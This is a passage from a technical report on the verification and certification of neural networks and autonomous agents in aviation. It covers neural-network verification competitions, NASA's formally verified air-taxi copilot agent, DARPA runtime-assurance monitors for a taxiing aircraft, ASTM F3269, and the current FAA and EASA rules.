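Researchers measure progress in neural network verification through an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. The problems range from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to image classifiers such as VGG16, whose standard version has about 138 million weights. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing.

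Memory is now a major limit on the size of networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with 262,144 neurons in a single layer and over a billion weights, allowing each of its 4,096 inputs to vary by 0.01 in either direction. Splitting the calculation between two GPUs halved the memory each needed.

Network depth caused more trouble. The shared calculation used the method that needed the least computation for some layers, and its bounds were off by almost 800 on a network labelled 256×6, which is too loose for most purposes. On a 256×2 network, they were off by less than a millionth. Another version shared only the storage of the weights and gave exactly the same bounds as one GPU. The researchers used it to prove one property of a large image classifier from the 2024 competition.

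The usual property to verify for an image classifier is local robustness, meaning that its answer for a particular picture stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small limit. This rules out the single-pixel trick for that picture if the change is within the limit. The original answer could still be wrong, and snow on a runway can change the pixels by far more than the limit.

Proofs about physical quantities are much closer to what a certification authority needs. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace and Boeing checked a collision avoidance network. When another aircraft was flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away, the network always turned away from it, as intended. But the verifier found a case in which the network didn't turn away from an aircraft approaching at the minimum distance.

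Engineers could state those requirements because the inputs were distances and directions. In 2018, Alves and colleagues called ACAS Xu a rare example of a network with an independent specification. For networks that use cameras, the lack of such a specification remains a bigger obstacle than computing power. Cofer thought in 2023 that simple networks with a few numerical inputs could meet even the highest assurance level, but that vision networks could not yet.

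Collins studied a network that predicts how much useful life a piece of equipment has left. One property of interest was monotonicity, such as whether the prediction ever rises when wear increases. Checking this means comparing two runs of the same network. The competition's older format could not express properties involving several runs, but Ladner and colleagues report that a new version released in 2026 can.

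Rounding remains a weakness because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and different computers may round differently. The 2026 competition therefore accepted a counterexample as proof of a violation only if a fixed reference program also calculated an output that broke the requirement. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in a very close case can still depend on how the program runs. If the limit on a steering command is 0.6, a manufacturer could allow for this by showing that rounding on the aircraft's own computer always adds less than 0.01, then proving that the command stays below 0.59.

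## Two later trials of formal verification and runtime assurance

The 2015 survey only suggested possible remedies. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, later tried several of them on working prototypes in two projects, the first for NASA, which relied mainly on proof, and the second for DARPA, which relied mainly on monitoring.

### An agent that helps an air taxi pilot

NASA's Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS) project produced a software agent that acts as copilot in a simulated air taxi. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe two scenarios in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*.

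In one scenario, tall buildings degrade the GPS signal. The aircraft can also work out its position from a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. The agent detects that the GPS position differs from the other two, tells the pilot, and waits for the pilot to say whether they agree that GPS is unreliable. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot abandons the landing, the agent suggests other sites with its reasons, and the pilot chooses one.

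The team looked for hazards in two stages. It first derived the safety requirements by applying crew resource management to the scenarios. The agent can detect a bad sensor, so it must tell the pilot and wait for an answer. If the pilot disagrees that the sensor is unreliable, the aircraft must keep using it, because the pilot is in command. This is the simplest way to settle who has authority, but it leaves a mistaken pilot flying on a bad sensor. The second stage examined what happens when the pilot doesn't behave as expected.

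A sensor counts as reliable if its position estimate is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. Suppose the limit is 20 metres, and GPS, lidar and IMU place the aircraft at 0, 15 and 30 metres along a street. All three pass, although GPS and IMU disagree by 30 metres. If GPS and IMU are both wrong by a similar amount, they pass and the accurate lidar fails.

### Proving what the pilot and the agent do together

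The researchers described the aircraft's sensors, the agent and the pilot in AADL, a language for modelling the architecture of embedded systems. They wrote contracts for the pilot and the agent, stating what each may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees. They then used a tool called AGREE to check whether these guarantees were enough to ensure the requirements for the pilot-agent team as a whole.

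Engineers can't impose a contract on a human, but they can write down the behaviour they expect and check it in a simulator. They can also enforce some of it through the display, for example by greying out the button for abandoning a landing when the aircraft isn't landing.

AGREE proved nine properties. The most interesting one concerns an aircraft that is using an unreliable sensor. At least one of these must then be true:

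- the pilot disagreed with the agent's warning;
- the sensor has only just become unreliable;
- no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

To see why, suppose the last two are false. Then one step earlier, the sensor was already unreliable and the agent could recommend a better one. The pilot's contract requires an answer to the warning. If the pilot had agreed, the agent's contract would have required it to switch sensors, and the aircraft would no longer be using the bad one. So the pilot must have disagreed.

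The argument fails if the pilot doesn't respond, which could easily happen when the pilot is busy. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, tested this case in an extended version of the model with AMASE, a tool that adds faults to AGREE's analysis. AMASE produced a two-step counterexample. In the first step, the aircraft is using an unreliable sensor, a reliable one is available, and the pilot doesn't respond. In the second, the aircraft is still using the unreliable sensor.

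In the extended design, the agent switches by itself if the error is in the most serious range and the pilot hasn't answered within five seconds. The errors in the counterexample were smaller, so the automatic switch, as described, would not have prevented it. The five-second wait could also matter between tall buildings, because an air taxi flying at 100 knots covers about 260 metres in that time.

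### From Soar to a model checker

These proofs show that the team is safe if the agent satisfies its contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues still had to check the agent itself. They had written it in Soar, a framework for building software that uses rules and memories to reason somewhat like people. Each Soar rule has conditions and actions. Soar repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions hold, selects an operation and carries it out.

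The team wrote a program that translates Soar into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker. Unlike checkers that handle only a finite list of states, nuXmv can work with whole and real numbers, so engineers don't have to round an altitude to the nearest thousand feet. The translation has four steps:

1. Expand Soar's shorthand and list every variable.
2. Work out whether each variable is a whole number, a real number or a named value, since Soar programs don't declare this.
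3. Create a cycle of two states. In "start", the model checks which rules apply, and in "run", it carries out the selected one.
4. Turn each rule into a case. For example, if the aircraft is taking off in vertical flight with the throttle below 0.9, the next operation is "takeoff".

Rules with priority go to the top of the list of cases. The translator supports only two levels, priority and no priority, so it can't represent a finer ranking.

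The model also needs some information about the aircraft. Without it, nuXmv found counterexamples in which the throttle was fully open but the altitude stayed at zero. The team therefore added relationships and limits from a simulation of the AW609, a tiltrotor aircraft. In another counterexample found without this information, a sensor failed and then recovered before the agent diagnosed the failure. That case seems more plausible, because a GPS signal may well come and go between buildings.

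The team ran 24 queries on the unreliable-sensor scenario, which took between 6 and 67 execution steps, and 26 on the aborted landing, which took between 44 and 140. Some checked that the agent could reach a desired state, such as a given altitude. Others checked that something never happened, such as the throttle exceeding 1.0, or that one event always led to another, such as a large GPS error causing the agent to mark the sensor as unreliable.

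The queries did not quite match the agent's contract. The contract refers to a "recommended" sensor, but the agent had no such variable, because the team had designed the agent and the architecture model in parallel. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that they could check only the closest equivalent. For changing sensors, it was roughly:

no replacement sensor selected, until (a sensor exceeds its error limit and the pilot agrees)

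Once the condition after "until" has come true, the formula no longer restricts anything. For example, the GPS might fail and the pilot might agree to use the lidar. If the lidar then failed, the agent could switch to the IMU without asking, and the formula would still hold. "Until" also requires the condition to come true eventually, so the proof applies only to a model in which some sensor always fails and the pilot always agrees.

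The nuXmv proofs also did not cover the arithmetic. A separate Java program calculated the differences between sensors, the routes and the nearby landing sites. The agent used those numbers to make decisions, and the proofs assumed they were correct.

### Nine errors

Proof and simulation together uncovered nine errors. Five were in the agent's design, two in the translation, one in the agent's requirements and one in the pilot's expected behaviour.

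One design error came from rules that covered throttle settings below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, which let the throttle exceed its maximum. A good tester would probably have tried that boundary. A second error was harder to spot: the agent recommended a replacement sensor without first checking that it was reliable, although the agent's contract in the architecture model required this check. The team noticed the error when it tried to match the contract with the agent's code. The proofs about the pilot and agent together did not apply to the agent until someone corrected it.

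The translation errors are more worrying for certification. In one case the translator gave a variable the wrong type, and nuXmv then proved properties that were false. The team became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately. A manufacturer relying on such a translator would need to qualify it to guard against errors like this.

The team did not run conventional tests for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the nine errors such tests would have caught. Still, finding nine errors in a small agent that handles two scenarios is useful before anyone flies with it.

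### Adding a learned warning threshold

Because pilots differ in how early they want to hear about a sensor that might be failing, the team let the agent learn the pilot's preferred warning threshold. Davis writes in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team then proved each requirement again for the resulting system.

The first learning agent thus learned a single number. The 2025 version learns separately for GPS, lidar and IMU:

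| Size of the error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Never warns |
| Level 1 | Learns from the pilot whether to warn |
| Level 2 | Learns from the pilot whether to warn |
| Safety range | Always warns |

The agent receives +1 when its decision matches the pilot's preference and −1 when it doesn't. With three sensors and two adjustable levels, it makes six yes-or-no choices, so once learning has settled there are only 64 possible combinations, few enough for engineers to check every one. The eight-gain flight controller discussed earlier had 100 million combinations.

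The contracts determine what happens in the normal and safety ranges, regardless of what the agent has learned. This is a small working example of the bounded adaptation that Honeywell preferred, and of Rushby's suggestion that learning should affect only performance. But the architecture model represents only the messages that make learning possible. It omits the learning itself, including how a pilot's answer changes the chance of a future warning.

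The experiment provides weaker evidence that the agent learns well. Its "pilot" was a script that called for a warning whenever the error reached level 2. A table in the same paper lists different preferences, including a GPS warning at level 1 but none at level 2. Warning about a small error but not a larger one would be strange, yet none of the published requirements forbids it. The agent also gave a score of 0.95 to warning about small IMU errors, which neither the script nor the table called for. These results are too inconsistent to support Ganeriwala and colleagues' conclusion that the agent successfully learned the pilot's preferences.

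Real pilots may also dismiss a correct warning just to clear the screen when they are busy, and the agent would respond by warning less often. The fixed safety range limits the harm if the designers have set its boundary correctly.

Verifying the learning as well as its limits is harder. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 framework that automatically translates Soar agents, including their reinforcement learning, into nuXmv. Their own study covers three toy models, including an agent that eats when hungry and drinks when thirsty. They translated these models by hand, left out learning, and did not run the automated verification.

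### A neural network that steers on the ground

The second project was part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, and used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform for the demonstration. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate.

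Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that the team accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and tried to keep such behavior from endangering the aircraft. The team did not try to certify the network directly, because nobody can trace its code to requirements.

Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using the network.

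| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's movement from GPS velocity | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up movement from measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available |

The vision monitor also corrects the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate from either of the others. These corrections are necessary because errors accumulate. A constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second grows to 6 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows to only half a metre after ten seconds, but 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor could therefore supervise the aircraft while it brakes to a stop, but not during a long taxi.

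A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. The system uses it to decide when the network may resume normal steering after an intervention.

### Slowing down before stopping

A contingency manager uses the best available estimate to choose one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The choice depends on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest.

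Suppose the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and is heading 10 degrees away from it. If it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

d = v² / (2 × 2)

At 10 metres per second, the aircraft needs 25 metres to stop and drifts another 4.3 metres sideways while stopping, so the manager must order a halt before the aircraft is more than 3.7 metres from the line. At 5 metres per second, the stopping distance falls to about 6 metres and the sideways drift to 1.1 metres, so the manager can wait until the aircraft is 6.9 metres from the line. Slowing down first also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

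As in the NASA project, the team modelled the architecture in AADL and verified its contracts with AGREE. It also used formal specifications to generate the contingency manager and the program that selects among the monitors, with proofs of correctness. The team used another tool, Resolute, to connect the architecture to an assurance case covering the choice of monitors, the correctness of the generated programs and the response to a problem.

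A proof of this kind depends on the numbers in the contracts. If a wet surface halved the braking in the example above, the aircraft that began to halt 3.7 metres from the line would need 50 metres to stop. It would finish about 12 metres out, even though the manager had followed its specification.

### Trained in the morning, tested in the afternoon

To make the network perform poorly, the team trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The team compared a run without the safety architecture to one with a monitor that could intervene. In another test, the team trained a network only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both tests to keep the aircraft safe. In the second, they commanded the aircraft to slow or halt when they predicted it would stray too far.

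Cofer's slides show these runs as pictures. They give no figures for how far the aircraft strayed with or without the monitor, or for how often it stopped. The frequency of stops matters because one of the team's two safety requirements was to minimise unnecessary stopping on the runway. An aircraft that stopped too often could stay near the line but would be unusable at an airport.

In Space Daily's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems*, DARPA describes the technologies demonstrated with Boeing as capable of "provably enhancing system safety". The proofs cover the logic that selects monitors and issues commands, while the evidence for the whole aircraft's behaviour is a demonstration under a few conditions.

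The choice of defect also favoured the monitors, because a change in the light can disrupt a camera but doesn't affect GPS. Losing GPS on a runway with snow over the centre line would be a harder test, because the network and the vision monitor would both perform poorly and only the inertial monitor would remain.

The network may not add much in this trial, because a GPS that can show where the aircraft is could also steer it. Monitoring takes less accuracy than following the line smoothly, since the monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is getting too close to the edge, but Cofer describes the GPS monitor as high-performance. The trial is more useful as practice for tasks where no simple alternative exists. For those tasks, Cofer questions whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

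### The standard behind the design

The taxiing trial followed F3269, a standard from the American standards organisation ASTM International. It used the 2017 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, which covered unmanned aircraft in flight. The 2021 replacement, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), is also mainly for unmanned aircraft but may suit parts of piloted aircraft and ground systems. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition in its 2026 volume.

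The standard applies to a "complex function", which can be anything that engineers have not developed under accepted practices such as DO-178C. That includes neural networks, industrial software whose source code is unavailable, and even a human. Four trusted components surround it:

| Component | Job | Closest match in the taxiing trial |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other trusted parts use it | Selecting and correcting the position estimates |
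| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and chooses a response | The monitors and the contingency manager's prediction |
| Switch | Passes on either the complex function's output or the fallback's | The change between NORMAL, SLOW and HALT |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Braking |

Designers set two limits. Crossing the outer limit counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The monitor acts at the inner limit, early enough for the recovery function to work. In the braking example, the outer limit is 8 metres and the inner limit is 3.7 metres at the higher speed. The monitor may later return control to the complex function, but designers have to prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth at the inner limit.

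In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the current edition of the standard, which they helped write. The trusted components must meet the assurance level normally required for the task the complex function performs. If steering is a Level A function, the monitor, switch and fallback must be Level A, but the network need not be.

For every condition in which they want the complex function to operate, designers must also check that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop one or prohibit operation in that condition. An aircraft taxiing without GPS or a visible line, for example, might have to stop within the few seconds for which its inertial estimate remains accurate.

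ASTM claims that the current edition lets a manufacturer update the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. This would suit neural networks, which developers retrain often. But if a retrained network leads the aircraft into danger ten times as often, the risk of an accident also rises tenfold, even with the same monitor and fallback. So a manufacturer would still need some evidence about each new version.

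ASTM noted in 2021 that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. It offered F3269 as a framework from which designers derive requirements for their own systems, but the standard does not itself authorize flight. NASA had also commissioned a study of runtime assurance, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020).

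### When the aircraft can't stop

Braking is an unusually good fallback because an aircraft stopped on the ground is usually safe, but it may be blocking a runway. Another aircraft three nautical miles away on approach at 140 knots would arrive in about 77 seconds, so someone would have to tell its crew to go around.

An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so the fallback must be able to fly it. This is possible for some dangers. For example, automatic ground collision avoidance takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground and steers it clear. According to NASA, which worked on the system, the US Air Force fitted it to its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and it reached the F-35 in late 2019. It had saved nine lives by the time of NASA's account. The current edition of F3269 uses this type of system as an example.

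A ground collision avoidance system, though, only has to detect one danger, perform a short manoeuvre and give control back, whereas the fallback for an automated copilot might have to finish the flight.

During landing, detecting a problem can be much easier than recovering from it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find inconsistent signals. A neural network locates features in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location, and the system then checks whether the features are consistent with one another. The four corners of a runway, for instance, provide eight image coordinates, two more than the six numbers needed to describe the aircraft's position and orientation, which makes it possible to detect some mistakes. But if the system rejects the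 camera-based estimate 200 feet above the ground, the aircraft still needs another way to land, or enough fuel and reliable navigation to go around.

In the second phase of the DARPA programme, Collins moved on to avoiding other aircraft in flight. The design in Cofer's slides includes a "baseline avoidance function" alongside the learned one, so the fallback also chooses a manoeuvre, and it has to work from whatever situation the network has created. If two aircraft are closing at 300 knots and the monitor takes five seconds to detect a bad manoeuvre, the fallback starts with about 770 metres less separation than the network had.

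## A neural network accepted by the FAA, and the rules in 2026

Collins Aerospace first asked the FAA to accept a neural network for a much easier task than steering or avoiding traffic. Its Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function suggests the best cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a compact network makes the recommendation in place of an algorithm that needs far more computing. The FAA and Collins have agreed on what evidence would show that this network is acceptable.

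### Why Collins started with cruise altitude

The most efficient cruising altitude usually rises during a flight because the jet gets lighter as it burns fuel, though wind and temperature also matter. A conventional program can estimate the fuel burn at each available altitude and pick the altitude that burns the least. A network trained on that program's answers can give nearly the same advice with much less computing.

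This makes the network unusually easy to test, because engineers can calculate the right answer independently. Suppose it has four inputs: weight, temperature, wind and speed. A grid with 50 values of each has 6.25 million points. If the conventional program takes a tenth of a second per point, it can calculate all the right answers in about a week.

Bad advice from the RCL function would mostly waste fuel, and the pilot can ignore it, so Collins and the FAA treated the function as Level D, where a failure has only minor effects. Ford, of Collins, says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* that they "started small."

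Level D also avoids the parts of DO-178C that suit neural networks worst. The standard requires structural coverage and most checks on low-level requirements only from Level C upwards. In an ordinary network every neuron takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2023) call the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to machine learning because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. Neither problem had to be solved in the RCL case, which limits its value as a precedent for more critical software.

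### What the FAA agreed to

The FAA uses issue papers to resolve questions that its existing guidance doesn't answer. An issue paper sets out the question, the FAA's position and the applicant's position, and the two sides work on it until the FAA can record a conclusion. Collins started the process with a white paper that covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work;
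- the training data, how engineers collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings used in training;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The resulting agreement, issue paper SP06883WI-Q, records a means of compliance for the network and applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of aircraft equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the network did not get a lower assurance level for being only one part of a larger program.

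An agreed means of compliance sets out what Collins has to show. It does not approve every product that contains the network, and another company with a different network would need its own agreement. The published account also omits the network's size, the amount of training data and the error rates, so outsiders can't judge how rigorous the evidence was.

Still, the agreement partly addresses Jacklin's 2008 complaint that officials had no approved adaptive controller to compare a new one with. They now have an accepted neural network, although it does not adapt.

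### How the FAA judges a trained model

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and used them to write its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the roadmap keeps existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate, and starts with low-risk uses. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights could provide experience.

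The roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which keep changing in use. The FAA will initially approve only learned systems, so the controller that Honeywell studied would not qualify.

Another of the roadmap's principles is to avoid treating AI as a person. Responsibility has to stay with the designers and developers. This principle fits poorly with the proposal to license software the way authorities license pilots.

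In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. The right-hand column below applies them to an imaginary altitude adviser.

| Characteristic | What it measures | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected answers in the data used to build the model | Within 300 feet of the reference calculation |
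| Behaviour | Output inside the operational design domain, and outside it | No advice if the aircraft is heavier than any in the data |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | An average error below 200 feet on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical estimate of how good the output is | 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong by over 1,000 feet |
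| Sensitivity | The change in output after a small change in input | One degree of temperature changes the answer by less than 100 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples of heavy aircraft on hot days as well as on cold ones |

Precision and expected error can differ widely, because a network may reproduce its training examples almost perfectly but do badly on new flights. Meeting the confidence requirement in the table would take about 3,000 randomly chosen tests with no large error.

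Even in this simple example, engineers should apply the sensitivity limit before rounding to an available altitude. Suppose the available cruising altitudes are 35,000 and 37,000 feet. If the calculated optimum rises by 20 feet, from 35,990 to 36,010, the recommended altitude correctly changes by 2,000 feet.

The FAA expects applicants to turn these characteristics into requirements for each system and then provide evidence about the system as deployed. This works well when a reference calculation can supply the right answers. For a neural network that processes camera images, the "expected output" is usually a label that a person or a simulator attached to an image, and that label may be wrong.

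### EASA's learning assurance

European regulators started with general guidance rather than a particular product. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how much authority they have, separate from the A-to-E assurance levels. A Level 1 system helps a person, who makes the decisions and carries out the actions. A Level 2 system can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all.

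By these definitions, the RCL function would be Level 1. The automated copilot in the 2018 Honeywell and SRI study would be Level 2 on a normal flight but would need Level 3 authority if the pilot became unconscious.

EASA's guidance centers on learning assurance. Ordinary development assurance is meant to find and correct mistakes made as engineers turn requirements into code, and learning assurance is meant to do the same for the process that turns data into a model. The applicant must show that the model meets its requirements, performs well enough on new data and tolerates small disturbances.

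Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from the aircraft's functions to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W:

1. Write requirements for the network and for its data.
2. Collect and label the data, then divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. Train the network and check it on the data held back for testing.
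4. Convert the trained network into software or hardware for the aircraft.
5. Check that the conversion has preserved the network's behaviour, then test it in the complete system.

The fourth step is necessary because engineers usually train networks on powerful computers that don't fit in an aircraft. Suppose the aircraft's computer rounds each weight to the nearest 1/128. A weight of 0.37 becomes about 0.367, and multiplying it by an input of 100 gives about 36.7 instead of 37. One such error may be harmless, but a network has thousands of weights and the errors can add up.

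According to Future Transport-News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, the W comes from two joint reports by EASA and the company Daedalean. The FAA later worked with Daedalean to see whether the process could satisfy the intent of American rules. During the trial, the landing system spotted a runway that was not in its training data from almost 5 kilometres away. That is encouraging, but one unfamiliar runway is very little evidence of how the system would perform at others.

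### How much training data can prove

One of EASA's objectives asks for measurable limits on how much worse a network could do on new data than on its training data. A standard formula shows why this is hard. If the training examples are a fair sample of real flights, the gap between the two error rates is at most

√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples, N is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and δ is the probability that the limit fails.

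For a network with 1,000 weights, each with 256 possible values, and a million training examples, the gap is at most about 5.3 percentage points when δ = 0.001. A network that is wrong on 1% of its training examples could therefore be wrong on as many as 6.3% of new ones. For a network with a million weights, the formula gives a limit of 166 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

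If the engineers use the million examples only for testing, N disappears from the formula and the limit falls to about 0.2 percentage points for a network of any size. This is a strong reason to keep the test data separate, but that is still two errors in a thousand, far more than the one in a billion that designers want for catastrophic failures. Tighter formulas exist, but they don't reduce the limit enough to reach that target.

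EASA acknowledges that methods for meeting some of its objectives don't exist yet at the highest levels of criticality. It has set these initial limits:

| What the applicant proposes | EASA's position |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning, frozen before approval | Acceptable at assurance levels C and D, but not A or B |
| Unsupervised learning, frozen before approval | Acceptable only at assurance level D |
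| Reinforcement learning | Not covered in 2024; a draft of June 2026 adds it |
| A system with Level 3 authority | Not covered in 2024; the same draft adds it |
| Learning that continues in operation | Not covered in 2024 |

EASA also rules out lower assurance levels for individual items within the part of a system that contains the network. This could weaken the case for runtime assurance, since ASTM standard F3269 lets designers use highly trusted monitors to check a less trusted network. A designer might argue that an independent monitor elsewhere in the aircraft justifies a lower level for the entire part containing the network. EASA's wording seems to allow this argument, but EASA would still have to accept it.

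Applicants could seek approval before a rule was finished. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, meaning an extra requirement for designs that existing rules don't properly cover. EASA wrote it for smaller aeroplanes after an applicant proposed a neural network. It requires the applicant to meet every relevant objective in the first concept paper, which made otherwise voluntary guidance binding for those projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

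### A joint standard that is running late

Manufacturers want one standard that both authorities accept, as they have with DO-178C. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. By then the industry was documenting the problem in some detail, for example in *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a machine-learning project that Carrico, of Collins, led at a research institute in Texas.

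The committee first published a statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988. It reviewed the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems, asked whether machine learning could fit them, and outlined what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues list its main concerns:

- existing standards don't deal with behaviour that comes from data instead of written requirements;
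- gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which ordinary tests may not reveal;
- designers and users may be unable to explain an output;
- conventional systems have to work with outputs whose accuracy is only statistical.

The new standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It uses the same W-shaped process as EASA and adds a layer of guidance between the aircraft-level guidelines in ARP4754B and the software standard DO-178C. Engineers would follow this guidance while preparing data, training the network and checking it. Programmers would then follow DO-178C, unchanged, to put the trained network on the aircraft's computer.

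Under the draft, engineers have to compare the trained network with the integrated version, a check that DO-178C can't provide by itself. The network may lose some accuracy when its parts run together, even if programmers implemented each part correctly.

The committee decided to limit the first issue to levels C and D because its members could not agree on guidance for A and B. That limit excludes most flight controls, even those whose networks never change in flight.

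EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late for Europe's rulemaking. The FAA objected that it focused on how developers build a network, with too little on the properties of the finished product. The FAA has a point, since careful records of data collection don't prove that the network works. But tests of the finished product can't show that failures are rare enough for the highest assurance levels, so a process standard is still useful for reducing mistakes that tests would miss.

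EASA's worry about timing now looks justified. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from August to mid-September 2025, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued that month, still lists ED-324 among almost 150 standards under development. Neither SAE nor EUROCAE appears to have published it since.

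### Where the European and American rules stand

EASA is writing binding requirements through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk AI, and its Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law. EASA has to turn those requirements into rules for aviation.

EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It contains general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply these requirements to particular areas of aviation. It was due in 2026, according to Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

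The public could comment on the first proposal until March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to those comments and that the second proposal was still to come. European applicants therefore still depend on special conditions and the concept papers.

EASA (2026) published the draft third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which includes the planners and expert systems in the 2015 Rockwell Collins and SIFT survey. It is EASA's first guidance on aircraft functions that run with no person present, but much more is needed before such a function could be approved to fly.

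The FAA does not appear to have issued a general rule or advisory circular on machine learning since its roadmap. It has published research, including GE's report on the Overarching Properties. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also published by the FAA, evaluates existing verification methods. Neither gives an applicant a ready-made way to comply, so the issue paper remains the practical route in the United States.

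A company selling the same network in the United States and Europe may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, warn that the cost could stop companies from using machine learning at all. They want the FAA and EASA to run joint trial projects and to accept each other's findings under the existing agreement on aviation safety between the United States and the European Union.

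### The contractors' recommendations, one by one

The table compares the three NASA-sponsored studies with the situation in 2026. The 2015 survey mainly identified gaps, so its rows list remedies implied by those gaps. Many of the European entries are still guidance or drafts.

| Recommendation | Study | Closest match in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep DO-178C and supplement it | Honeywell, 2013 | A new layer for machine learning above an unchanged DO-178C | Adopted in another form |
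| Use the system engineers' model as the software requirements | Honeywell, 2013 | Programmers implement a trained model that engineers have already checked | Adopted in another form |
| Give credit for mathematical analysis | Honeywell, 2013 | DO-333 already does so for conventional software; EASA is exploring it for networks | Partly adopted |
| Measure coverage of the learned state space | Honeywell, 2013 | Checks that data cover the intended operating conditions | Adopted in another form |
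| Allow learning in flight within proven limits | Honeywell, 2013 | Only frozen models | Left aside |
| Try the approach on a real adaptive controller | Honeywell, 2013 | The RCL network, which doesn't adapt | Left aside |
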